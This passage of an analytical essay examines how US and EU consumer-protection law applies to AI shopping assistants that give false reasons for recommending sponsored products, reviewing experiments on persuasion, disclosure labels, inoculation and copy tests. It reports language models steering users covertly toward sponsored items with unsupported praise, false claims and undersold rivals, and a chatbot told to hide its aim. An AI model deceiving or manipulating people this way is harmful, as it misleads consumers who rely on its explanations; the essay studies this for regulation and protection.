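A disclosure can succeed legally without reducing sales, because a shopper who understands that a laptop is an advertised product may still want it. The FTC is concerned with whether she understood. The experiment's closest measure of this is whether people noticed any bias, and only 39.9% did, despite the warning and the labels. That low figure may not mean the disclosure failed, since someone who saw the word "Sponsored" might not describe an openly labeled promotion as bias. The researchers suspect something similar, that people registered the label without connecting it to the assistant's arguments. Asking people whether the book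 they chose was sponsored would have been closer to the legal test.

### How the models sold the books

The researchers identified eleven techniques in the transcripts, six for promoting a book and five for talking one down. They then compared how often the models used each technique on sponsored and unsponsored books in the same conversation. These are the main differences for persuasion without a label:

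| Technique | Difference in use (points) |
|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | 96 more for sponsored books |
| Linking the book to the reader's stated tastes | 65 more for sponsored books |
| Plausible praise from critics or readers that the catalog did not support | 43 more for sponsored books |
| Citing the book's popularity | 33 more for sponsored books |
| Claims the catalog showed to be false | 3 more for sponsored books |
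| Caveats and warnings | 55 more for the other books |
| Flat, minimal descriptions | 42 more for the other books |

Deception law covers these techniques unevenly. Superlatives are mostly puffery, which is not actionable. Unsupported praise is easier to challenge, since a seller needs a reasonable basis for saying that critics loved a book. Linking the book to a reader's tastes is a claim that it fits her, and it may also imply that the model looked for a book to suit her, which would be a false claim about the process. But a dull description of a rival book contains no false statement.

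The dull descriptions and the caveats were also the techniques most strongly associated with people choosing the sponsored book. The models chose when to use them, so this correlation doesn't prove that the techniques worked. If they did, that would help explain why the label had only a weak effect, because a "Sponsored" label on one book doesn't show readers that the assistant has undersold the other four.

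In the labeled group, the models used nearly the same techniques, but they also occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A store that lets its assistant comment on a label may therefore make the label even less effective.

### Materiality and injury

The experiment is good evidence that an assistant's descriptions are material. The sponsored book was listed first in both the neutral and the persuasive chats, so the 34-point difference came from what the models wrote. The experiment does not isolate the effect of a false process claim, because the models changed the praise, caveats and length of their descriptions together.

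It is less clear whether the sponsorship itself is material. A company would point out that people who knew about it chose sponsored books almost as often. The FTC could answer that some people changed their minds when the researchers told them which books were sponsored. In the unlabeled persuasion group, about 152 of 404 people had kept their book. After the disclosure, 26 of them took the dollar instead, and 5 people switched the other way. So the information mattered to roughly one in six of those who had kept their book, some of whom had probably not chosen a sponsored one. The law sets no percentage for a "significant minority", but one in six is not trivial.

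Here too, the company can reasonably reply that people in the labeled group changed their minds just as often, even though the labels had disclosed the sponsorship from the start. Either the labels hadn't informed them, or they were reacting to learning that they had been in a study of manipulation. On the search page, where no model had tried to persuade anyone, the fall was only 1.2 points and not statistically significant.

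The evidence of injury is weak. People who had talked to a persuasive model kept their books at least as often as other participants and were about as confident that the book suited them. Most of those who kept a book still wanted it after learning the truth. But the experiment was very unlikely to find an injury, because the researchers paid for the books and picked the sponsored ones at random. Books are also a matter of taste, and over 60% of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen.

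To measure injury, researchers would have to make the sponsored product worse or more expensive, as Wu and colleagues did with flights at almost twice the price, and let people spend their own money. A case based on unfairness would need evidence of this kind.

### People who notice are still persuaded

An earlier experiment suggests that noticing the persuasion may not be enough. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), Werner, Soraperra and colleagues asked people to make a hypothetical choice between two products after talking to an assistant based on GPT-4. They had told the assistant to steer people subtly toward one product without lying. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if it had steered them toward the other product. David Parkes, one of the researchers, had been Trivago's expert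 witness.

Around 61% of participants noticed the steering, far more than in the e-book study, perhaps because they had only two products to compare. The steering still had a significant effect on those who noticed it, though a smaller one than on those who didn't. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly gives some people a warning.

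*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports such an experiment, on political opinions instead of purchases. In it, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, which told it to argue for the policy, use facts and evidence, and not reveal its aim. Their support rose by 6.3 points.

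The plain AI label probably failed because participants already knew what it disclosed. At least 98% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. The instructions did give them new information. A "Sponsored" label falls somewhere in between, because the shopper learns that somebody paid but not what the assistant is doing as a result.

This is the most encouraging result for disclosure, although participants who read the chatbot's instructions were still swayed half as much as those who hadn't. A store's disclosure might not work as well. The instructions in the experiment told the chatbot to conceal its goal, which would make people suspicious, and the experiment doesn't show how much that detail contributed. The effect may also fade as people see the same notice repeatedly.

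More specific warnings do not always work either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used an assistant that was sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with them. A banner warning them about this slightly lowered their trust in the assistant and how objective they thought it was, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. A regulator who measured only whether people became more skeptical would have judged the warning a success.

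### When advisers admit a conflict

Disclosure can also make advice from humans more misleading. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were high. These advisers exaggerated more when they knew the guesser would be told about their incentive. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and ended up worse off than guessers who weren't told.

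The guessers struggled because they knew about the bias but not how large it was. A laptop shopper who sees "Sponsored" likewise can't tell whether the payment moved laptop A up from second place or from fortieth.

The advisers may have exaggerated because they felt the warning made it acceptable, or because they expected the guesser to discount their advice. A store could get the same result from a language model that has neither motive. If a label reduces sales and the store keeps tuning its assistant to increase them, the tuning will favor stronger wording until sales recover.

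Research on advertising labels is more favorable to disclosure. A 2020 meta-analysis by Martin Eisend and colleagues found that disclosing sponsorship, on average, helps people recognize advertising and lowers their opinion of the brand. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite Sophie Boerman and colleagues' 2017 study of Facebook posts for the idea that a disclosure works when it reveals an intent people did not already know about. By that reasoning, a label should have more effect on a general-purpose chatbot than on a store's own assistant, which shoppers already expect to sell them things.

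### Advertising in assistants now

The largest assistants have so far mostly kept advertisements apart from their answers. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) reported their arrival in Europe in late August. They appear below answers on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that they are always labeled and visually separate. Google is less strict. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), it can place advertisements above, below and, in some countries, within its AI Overviews.

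Separating ads from answers makes it much easier for a label to work than it was in the e-book experiment. The separation also depends on an express claim about how ChatGPT produces every answer. OpenAI says on its help pages that advertisements run on separate systems and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" ChatGPT's responses. If that claim were false, the FTC would have a much simpler case than the one against the silent laptop store.

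By the end of June 2026, OpenAI had changed the label on ChatGPT ads from "Sponsored" to "Ad" and moved it from the top left of the ad box to the right-hand side, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label*. "Ad" is arguably plainer and closer to the FTC's old suggestion of "ADVERTISEMENT", but the new position is harder to defend because FTC staff advised search engines in 2013 to put the label directly in front of a paid result or in the upper-left corner of a block of paid results.

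In August 2026 OpenAI began to allow some advertisements for health and financial products, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. This also raises the stakes of misleading recommendations, because a bad loan recommendation can do far more damage than a bad book recommendation.

In September OpenAI announced a test of a format that looks much more like the e-book experiment. *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes "Sponsored Agents", which let a person who clicks on an advertisement start a conversation with a business-sponsored agent. That person has presumably seen the label before the conversation begins, as the FTC's rule on timing requires. But the agent may then argue for the seller's products at length, and more than half of the e-book readers chose the sponsored book in that situation. The FTC's 2026 proposal on steering would require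 persistent disclosure, so one label at the start might not be enough.

No regulator seems to have ruled yet on whether any of these labels is adequate.

### Naming the commission as a reason

Suppose the store adds a "Sponsored" label but still tells the shopper, "We chose this laptop because it has the longest battery life in your budget." She now knows that somebody paid, but that doesn't obviously contradict the explanation, since a seller might well pay to promote a laptop that would have come first anyway. So the label doesn't correct the false claim about how the store chose the laptop.

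The alternative is to correct the explanation itself: "This laptop comes first because its seller pays us a higher commission. Otherwise we would have shown you laptop B, which has better reviews but runs for 13 hours on a charge instead of 15."

This version gives no false reason that a label would need to correct. It also tells the shopper exactly what the payment changed, which deals with the problem the coin guessers could not overcome. And it describes laptop B fairly, which the persuasive models in the e-book experiment seldom did for the books they were not selling.

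None of these experiments tested an explanation of this kind. The one in which people read the chatbot's instructions comes closest, and its result is promising. The e-book experiment could be adapted quite easily by showing one group a label, another the corrected reason, and a third no reason. The researchers should record which book people pick and ask them why they think the assistant chose the one it did.

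There is some evidence that changing what an assistant writes can do more than a label. Maier and colleagues tested four kinds of request that customers could use to resist sponsored recommendations. The most effective, asking for a table, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. They measured what the models recommended, not what people bought. A store can't expect its customers to know to ask for a table, but it could show one without being asked.

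Correcting the explanation is harder than adding a label because the store has to test whether the commission changed the result. If a language model picks the laptop, the store might only be able to report how often payments change the model's recommendations. The store should also write the sentence about the commission rather than leave it to the model, since a model instructed to sell might write that sellers pay more when they have confidence in their products.

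Many stores would refuse to disclose that commissions affect their rankings because they would lose sales. If disclosure would reduce sales, the commission is material, and a store that wants to keep those sales honestly can stop using commissions to rank products.

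## Can people learn to resist persuasion?

Most adults know without a label that a car salesman wants to sell them a car, and they discount what he tells them because they have sometimes regretted past purchases. If shoppers come to treat an AI assistant's reasons the same way, false explanations will do less damage and the law will have less to correct. But shoppers may also stop believing good reasons along with bad ones.

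### Recognizing a tactic

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) is the best-known account of how this caution develops. Friestad and Wright argued that earlier research had ignored what people know about the goals and tactics of those who try to persuade them. People pick up this knowledge over a lifetime, from their own purchases, from friends and from public commentary on advertising.

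Once a person recognizes part of a message as a tactic, its meaning changes for her. The first time a shopper reads "only two left at this price," she takes it as information about the store's stock. After seeing the same line every day for a month, she reads it as an attempt to hurry her.

The same could happen to "because it has the longest battery life in your budget". If shoppers learn that assistants attach an attractive reason to whichever product pays best, they will stop taking the sentence as an explanation of how the assistant chose. The store's argument that "because" only introduces a reason to buy would then become correct, but only because so many assistants had misled people.

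Research since 1994 broadly supports the model. According to *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, most studies find that persuasion knowledge makes people resist persuasion more and think less of the marketer, but the results vary considerably. Thinking less of a marketer also doesn't make someone better at telling which of the marketer's claims are false.

### Being fooled first

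People tend to believe that advertising works on others but not on themselves. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and two colleagues tested whether this belief hinders learning. They taught students to trust authority figures in advertisements who are experts on the product, but not those who only look like experts.

In the first of three studies, the lesson made advertisements with fake authorities less persuasive and those with real experts more persuasive. In the second, the effect lasted for days and appeared outside the laboratory. The third compared two ways of teaching the lesson. The researchers simply told some students that they were vulnerable to fake authorities. They asked others to rate an advertisement first, then pointed out that anyone who had found it even somewhat convincing had been fooled. Only the students who had seen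 their own mistake became clearly more resistant.

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI, arguing that people need to experience an AI system's failures, not just read about them. This is plausible, but shoppers can learn from being deceived only if someone tells them it happened.

### A weakened dose

William McGuire proposed in 1961 that people could build resistance to persuasion much as they gain immunity from a vaccine. They first encounter a weak version of an argument along with its refutation, which prepares them for a stronger version later. His early experiments used beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Because people had never had to defend these beliefs, a good argument against them was surprisingly effective, and practicing against a weak one helped people resist it. *From Diagnosis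 to Inoculation* cites a 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains, which found that the protection extends to arguments the treatment did not cover.

More recent work teaches people to recognize techniques instead of defending particular beliefs. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five videos of about 90 seconds each. Every video warned viewers about one technique, such as scapegoating or a false choice between two options, and showed a harmless example. In six randomized trials, 6,464 people watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one and then rated ten invented social media posts. Some posts used the technique, and others made a similar point without it.

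The videos most improved people's ability to recognize a technique, which was the skill they taught most directly. In the first five trials, that improvement ranged from 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. At the top of that range, a person who had seen the video would outscore one who hadn't about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if the video had no effect. The largest improvement in telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones was 0.32 standard deviations (about 59% of the time), and the largest improvement in decisions about what to share was 0.22 (about 56%).

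The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube and asked some viewers one question within a day. They collected 22,632 answers, about half from people who had not seen a video. Viewers recognized the technique more often than non-viewers, but the effect was slightly smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. If half the non-viewers answered correctly, the videos added about 4.5 percentage points.

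Recognizing a technique on request is also easier than noticing it while scrolling. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, question whether the first skill leads to the second. But the evidence is mixed. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 2,430 people in Britain real misinformation on a simulated platform. Inoculation reduced their engagement with it more than tags marking posts as false did.

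The protection also wears off. In 2025 Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported five experiments that followed 11,759 people over time. The effects of texts and videos could last a month, but the effects of games faded faster, and reminders helped. Someone who buys a laptop every four years could therefore lose the protection long before the next purchase.

### Better judgment or more doubt

The main objection to this research is that training may simply make people doubt everything, which a study could easily miss. Suppose that before training, people accept 80% of true claims and 50% of false ones. One kind of training makes them more suspicious of all claims, while another makes them more suspicious of only the false ones. Both reduce acceptance of false claims, so a study that tests only false claims might not distinguish them.

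| | Before training | General doubt | Better judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| False claims accepted | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| d-prime | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.37 |

A researcher who tested only false claims would report the same 20-point success for both kinds of training. Researchers can distinguish the two with signal detection theory, which separately measures a person's ability to tell true claims from false ones and her general readiness to say "true". To calculate d-prime, the usual measure of this ability, a researcher converts the acceptance rates for true and false claims into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, then subtracts the figure for false claims from the figure for true ones.

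Before training, 80% converts to 0.84 and 50% to 0, so d-prime is 0.84. After general doubt sets in, 60% converts to 0.25 and 30% to −0.52, so d-prime is 0.78. People's ability to discriminate has worsened, but only slightly.

General doubt, like explanations that make people accept more of everything, helps or hurts depending on how many claims are false. It raises the share of claims that people judge correctly from 53% to 69% when nine in ten are false, but lowers it from 77% to 61% when only one in ten is false.

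In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham used this approach to reanalyze five earlier experiments on games that teach people about misinformation. One was *Bad News*, in which players pose as fake news producers. According to *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, they found that the game made people more willing to call posts false but no better at telling true posts from false ones. For one experiment, they added people's ratings of three true tweets, which the original researchers had collected but not reported. *Mixed News* also presents a new experiment with much the same result. It cautions that players may only have changed how they used the rating scale, not what they believed.

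Several studies suggest that people can learn to spot false claims without becoming more suspicious of everything. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a 2023 meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculation lowered belief in false items by 0.36 standard deviations and raised belief in true ones by 0.20, whereas general doubt would have lowered both. In 2025 Almog Simchon and colleagues used signal detection to analyze 33 experiments and found that people got better at telling true from false without a general shift toward doubt, although the team included Sander van der Linden, one of the creators of *Bad News*. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a treatment focused on accuracy made people better at spotting false claims against climate action without making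 them noticeably more suspicious of true ones.

The objection therefore seems to hold for some of the games but not for inoculation in general. Roozenbeek and colleagues scored their videos from the start on the difference between people's ratings of manipulative and neutral posts. In 2024, Johannes Leder and colleagues reported that *Bad News* improved discernment when players also did exercises with feedback on whether their judgments were right.

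But none of these treatments would solve the laptop shopper's problem. They teach people to recognize features of a message, such as emotional language. The sentence about battery life has no such feature, and it would read the same if battery life really had determined the ranking. At most, she can learn that assistants are sometimes paid, which gives her a reason to doubt all their explanations but no way to identify the false ones.

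### Deciding before the machine does

Another approach is to change how people use an AI system, whatever they know about persuasion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates while keeping its flavor. An AI system suggested replacements, some of which were wrong. The researchers compared ordinary explanations with three designs that made people think first. One required people to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked.

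These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited most, and people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. A store that tracks customer ratings is therefore unlikely to adopt these designs voluntarily, just as it would hesitate to let its assistant argue against its own recommendation.

A shopper could do something similar herself by writing down what she wants before she opens the chat. If she wrote "good reviews", she would be more likely to notice that laptop B has better ones. She could then judge how well laptop A fits her needs, but she still couldn't tell why the assistant put it first.

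### Warnings about AI persuasion

The most encouraging recent result is in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed political issues with a language model that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that such models can be "prompted" to persuade, may have motives besides accuracy, and may present only one side of an issue. Across the two experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 59%). Telling people which way the model would argue had no significant additional effect.

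The absolute effect is smaller, about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations had not moved people far to begin with. In the second experiment, the effect of the general warning alone narrowly missed statistical significance.

Orchinik and Rand also found no significant drop in trust in AI, and suggest that the warning protected people specifically against persuasion. That doesn't rule out the possibility that the warning made people doubt whatever an AI told them, since every model in the study was trying to persuade. To test whether people had become more discerning, the researchers would have to give the same warning to people who then talked to a balanced assistant, and see whether they rejected good information too.

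Telling people only that AI wrote a message does little to help them resist it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The arguments raised support for the policies by almost 10 points on average. Nearly everyone shown the AI label believed it, but it did not significantly change how much the argument persuaded them.

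*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) surveys earlier experiments, including some in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-generated. In one, people thought the source was less competent but were just as willing to use its advice.

Friestad and Wright's model could explain why the label and the warning had different effects, since the label identifies only the speaker, while the warning identifies an aim. The chatbot instructions that halved persuasion in the disclosure experiment also revealed an aim.

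But warning people about an AI's bias can fail to protect them. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about a public issue with an AI assistant whose suggestions for completing their sentences always favored one side. Their own views shifted toward the assistant's, and most of them noticed neither the bias nor its influence. Warning them about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift.

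The suggestions influenced people more when they wrote with them than when they read them as fixed text, partly because they had worked the ideas into their own writing. That may be why the warning failed, since people finishing their own sentences have no one else's argument to push back against. If a shopping assistant argues for a particular laptop, a warning might help. But if it only decides which questions to ask a shopper, she may not see anything to resist.

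### Training for a quarter of an hour

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a longer lesson in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, and one of their tasks resembled the laptop example. In a tutorial of about 15 minutes, people played the part of a language model in training. They predicted words, imitated sample answers and chose the responses that would earn the most reward. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked with one of three persuasive AI assistants. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second tried to get money for no stated purpose, and the third helped people book a hotel in New York while promoting hotels marked "Featured".

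Across all three tasks, the odds of being persuaded were 42% lower in the trained group. The result was only just significant, and about 90 people per task was too few to show how well the training worked for hotels alone. The payments were also imaginary, and the researchers tested people right after the lesson.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that training reduced persuasion for the charity as well as for the swindler, which looks like general doubt. They are reassured by the hotel task, where trained people rated the assistant more truthful, at 6.2 out of 7 compared with 5.3. I find this worrying because the hotel assistant's most common tactic was biased information, followed by claims of scarcity, and the trained people also found the assistant more persuasive. A lesson in how language models work may have made them more confident in an assistant that was steering them.

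### Who gets the feedback

All of these lessons came from a researcher who knew the right answers. In everyday life, people learn about persuasion from what happens after they act on it. A shopper who believes a salesman's promise about battery life finds out within a week whether it was true. She can then be more careful with that claim, that salesman or that store.

She gets no such feedback on an assistant's process claim, because she can't learn why the assistant picked laptop A by using it. If she regrets the purchase, she may blame the manufacturer, or herself for not mentioning that she drops things. Most people also don't notice the persuasion while it is happening. In the e-book experiment, fewer than a quarter of those who talked to an unlabeled persuasive model noticed any bias.

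People also learn from each other, and assistants make that harder too. When every customer hears the same pitch, friends can recognize it when they talk. The student, the designer and the nervous first-time buyer were each given a different reason to buy the same laptop, so they could compare what they were told and still miss the pattern.

If the store's assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, the store can learn within days which wording sells best and start using it, while the shopper makes one such purchase every few years. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) makes the broader argument that people have had thousands of years to learn one another's worst habits and to develop laws, norms and markets that restrain them, but AI systems may change too fast for anyone to develop the equivalent.

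The store could supply the missing feedback by showing the shopper, after a purchase, which laptop would have come first without the commission. She would learn that she had been misled, as the students did when Sagarin's team told them, and she would learn about that store instead of becoming suspicious of all assistants. Stores are unlikely to volunteer this, but a regulator could require it after finding a violation, or publish the results of its own tests.

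### From the credulous to the reasonable consumer

American law once expected very little caution from consumers. In *FTC v. Standard Education Society* (1937), salesmen had told people they would get an encyclopedia free if they paid for its updates. A lower court thought hardly anyone could be foolish enough to believe this. The Supreme Court disagreed, and Justice Black wrote that laws "are made to protect the trusting as well as the suspicious".

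Courts have applied deceptive advertising law to protect even very credulous consumers. In 1944 a federal appeals court upheld an order against a skin cream called Rejuvenescence because the law protects "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". That same year, in *Gelb v. FTC*, the court upheld an order against the claim that Clairol dye colored hair "permanently", even though it doubted that any user would expect the dye to color hair that had not yet grown.

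In 1963 the Commission retreated in *Heinz W. Kirchner*, the source of the Danish pastry example. Advertisements called a swimming aid "invisible" under a bathing suit, and the Commission declined to protect anyone who thought the device itself could not be seen. The 1983 statement made the reasonable consumer the general test. It also required that a practice be "likely" to mislead, where many older decisions had required only a tendency or capacity to do so. The FTC presented this as a summary of existing law. Commissioner Michael Pertschuk, one of the two dissenters, objected in a 1984 case that the new standard withdrew protection from people who do not act reasonably.

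The change was smaller than it sounds, because the agency does not use the most careful consumers as its standard. If 70% of shoppers have learned to treat "because" as sales talk and 30% still take it literally, a false explanation misleads the 30%, who are surely a significant minority.

The FTC also looks beyond what people know when a seller targets a particular group. The statement cites a case about a weight-loss product sold to people who dreaded dieting, for whom the promise of losing weight without it was "the Siren's call". In another case, a company arranged travel for seriously ill people who hoped for an operation that did not exist. Both groups could in principle have known better, but what they wanted made the claims hard to resist.

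This rule matters more when an assistant adapts to each person. If it asks the nervous buyer whether this is her first laptop and changes its reasons to suit her answer, the store has arguably targeted first-time buyers. The agency would ask how a reasonable first-time buyer would understand the explanation, and such a buyer has had little chance to learn to resist persuasion. The statement says its list of groups is only illustrative, so the agency could add first-time buyers.

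European law has moved in a similar direction from a stricter starting point, since its standard of a circumspect average consumer seems to assume that people have already learned to be careful. In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), decided in November 2024, the EU Court of Justice considered an Italian lender that had offered customers unrelated insurance together with personal loans. An Italian court asked whether the average consumer should still be considered perfectly rational.

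The Court kept the definition but held that it allows for the possibility that cognitive biases impair a person's decisions. It did not hold that exploiting a bias is always unfair. Offering a loan and insurance together is not always unfair either, so a regulator still has to show that the practice is likely to distort the average consumer's behavior. If the regulator finds the practice unfair, the Court allows it to require a reasonable pause between the two contracts, unless a less restrictive measure would work as well. The pause resembles the designs Buçinca's team tested, but it does not depend on a store choosing to adopt it.

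### Should the law expect caution?

A company could argue that the law already relies on consumers learning to be cautious. Puffery is legal because everyone has learned to ignore words like "perfect", and under the 1983 statement the FTC considers how familiar the public is with a product or service. As assistants become common, a reasonable consumer should know that a store's assistant works for the store. If the law protected people from every misunderstanding they could learn to avoid, they would have less reason to learn, and honest stores would have to add disclaimers for the few who never do. Orchinik and Rand's short warning suggests that this caution is not very hard to learn.

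The reply is that this favors stores that change their wording faster than shoppers learn to resist it. Suppose a new way of wording explanations misleads most shoppers for two years before they catch on. A law that assumed shoppers were cautious from the start would permit the wording for those two years. By the time shoppers were cautious, the wording would have stopped working and the store would have moved on to another. Even the short warning, which came from researchers rather than experience, left about half the persuasive effect in place.

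The comparison with puffery is also weak. A shopper loses nothing by ignoring "your perfect laptop", but she asked the assistant for its reasons because she wanted to use them. A ban on false claims is partly meant to make it sensible to believe true ones. If she learns to ignore the assistant's reasons too, honest stores will find it harder to inform her and will have less reason to keep their explanations faithful.

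Neither argument requires the law to decide in advance how wary people are. How shoppers currently understand "because" is a factual question, and the answer can change. If most of them come to read it as sales talk, the FTC's case will get weaker, as it should. What shoppers could have learned is a separate question. So is whether they could reasonably have avoided an injury, which is part of the unfairness test.

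The FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended it. A store that designs its assistant to sound like an impartial adviser would therefore struggle to argue that shoppers should have known better than to believe it.

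## How could deception be proved when every user sees a different explanation?

To show that an explanation is deceptive, the FTC has to establish what people take it to mean. The agency developed its net impression test for advertisements that everyone saw in the same form. The laptop store's assistant can give each customer a different explanation, so one misleading explanation proves little about what the store told its other customers. The assistant may also adapt its wording to a shopper's weaknesses, and a judge who doesn't share them may not see why the explanation is misleading.

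Personalization also makes it harder to say who the reasonable consumer is. In Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard*, the consultant Ceren Canal Aruoba points out that when everyone receives different information, a court has to ask "reasonable" compared to whom. The FTC can still study shoppers as a group, even if no two of them read the same words, when the assistant responds to a trait many of them share, such as never having bought a laptop. A group survey becomes impossible when the assistant responds to a hundred details of one shopper's life, because no other shopper fits that description.

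### Reading the explanation

The simplest cases need no survey because the text of an advertisement is enough to prove that it makes an express claim, according to the FTC's *Building a Record on Advertising Meaning and Substantiation* (2002). If investigators draw 1,000 of the store's explanations at random and 500 state that the store "chose this laptop because" of some feature, they can estimate that about half of all its explanations do so, give or take 3 percentage points.

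Reading the advertisement has also been enough to establish implied claims in the vast majority of the FTC's cases. A federal appeals court approved this method in *Kraft, Inc., Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (Flaum, 1992). Kraft had truthfully advertised that it used five ounces of milk in each cheese slice and praised the calcium in its cheese. But processing removes about 30% of the milk's calcium, and the FTC found that the advertisements falsely implied a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk. Kraft argued that the commissioners could not know what consumers would infer without asking them. The court held that the commissioners could rely on their own analysis if an implied claim was "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement".

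By that standard, the FTC could probably find a claim of neutrality in a "Chosen for you" badge above the words "because it has the longest battery life". It would have more trouble finding one in "I'd go for this one" at the end of a long chat, and would need outside evidence, such as the store's marketing plans, an expert's opinion or a copy test.

The FTC's case against ECM BioFilms shows how much experts can disagree over copy tests. The company sold an additive that supposedly made plastic "biodegradable", and the FTC said the word implied that the plastic would break down within five years. The agency's expert, Shane Frederick, collected nearly 29,000 answers online. The label raised the share of people who expected a plastic bottle to decompose within five years from 13% to at least 44%. The company's expert, David Stewart, telephoned 400 people. Of those who gave a length of time,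 64% said five years or less, but he calculated that the people who said this made up only 23% of everyone he had called. By those figures, only about 144 of the 400 gave a length of time.

The administrative judge who first heard the case found that Frederick's survey did not meet generally accepted standards, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Administrative Law Judge Rejects FTC's Claim* reported. The commissioners disagreed and relied on both surveys. Stranch (2017), writing for another appeals court in *ECM BioFilms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, upheld their finding and added that the company's own survey would have been enough evidence.

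### How many people are enough

Courts ask whether a claim misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers, and they have avoided turning this into a number. But Willis, Hastak and King (2018), in *Customer Confusion Audits*, a report for Australia's financial regulator, found that the lowest rates courts and the FTC have accepted in deception cases are around 10%. The evidence was sufficient in each of these cases:

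| Case | Product | Share of people misled |
|---|---|---|
| ITT Continental Baking (1973) | Bread | 9–10% |
| Firestone (1973) | Tires | 10% or 15% |
| Telebrands (2005) | Electronic exercise belts | 10.5–17.3% |
| ECM BioFilms (2017) | Plastic additive | 20–36 points more than without the label, or 23% in the company's survey |

These figures are not strictly comparable. Stewart's 23%, for example, was measured without a control group. The 10% figure is also not a firm threshold. In a 2004 lawsuit between two drinks companies, under a different statute, a court decided that 11% was not enough.

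### A copy test for the laptop

Suppose the FTC recruits 800 laptop shoppers and randomly splits them into two equal groups. One group sees the store's page with the sentence "We chose this laptop because it has the longest battery life in your budget." The control group sees the same page with "This laptop has the longest battery life in your budget." An interviewer then asks everyone how they think the store ranked the laptops.

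In the first group, 46% believe that the ranking used only the shopper's needs, compared with 18% in the control group. This belief is false because commissions always count. The difference of 28 percentage points is the effect of telling people why the store chose the laptop.

The standard error is the square root of [(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 400) + (0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 400)], or about 3.1 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 22 to 34 points. Even its low end is well above the rates in the older cases.

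The control must keep everything except the words the FTC is challenging. Both groups need to see the same laptop, price, photograph and battery claim, and the same description of the shopper's needs. If the control left out the battery life, the store could argue that people were impressed by the battery rather than the word "because". If both pages carried the "Chosen for you" badge, the test would not measure the badge's effect, and the FTC would need another control without it.

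Willis and colleagues note that a control can either remove the suspect words or correct them. If the control page corrected the words by saying that commissions had affected the ranking, perhaps only 5% of people would still think it neutral, and the difference would grow to 41 points. That larger difference would show how much a disclosure could achieve, but it would exaggerate how many people the word "because" had misled.

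The FTC subtracts the 18% because those people would have been mistaken anyway. They matter more if the store gives no reasons at all. Nearly a fifth of its customers would be relying on the store to be neutral when it isn't, and the store would profit from their mistake without having said anything to cause it.

The way questions are asked can also change the result. Some people will guess if the interviewer offers a list of answers, and some will leave out things they believe if she asks an open question. She could start with an open question and then offer the list.

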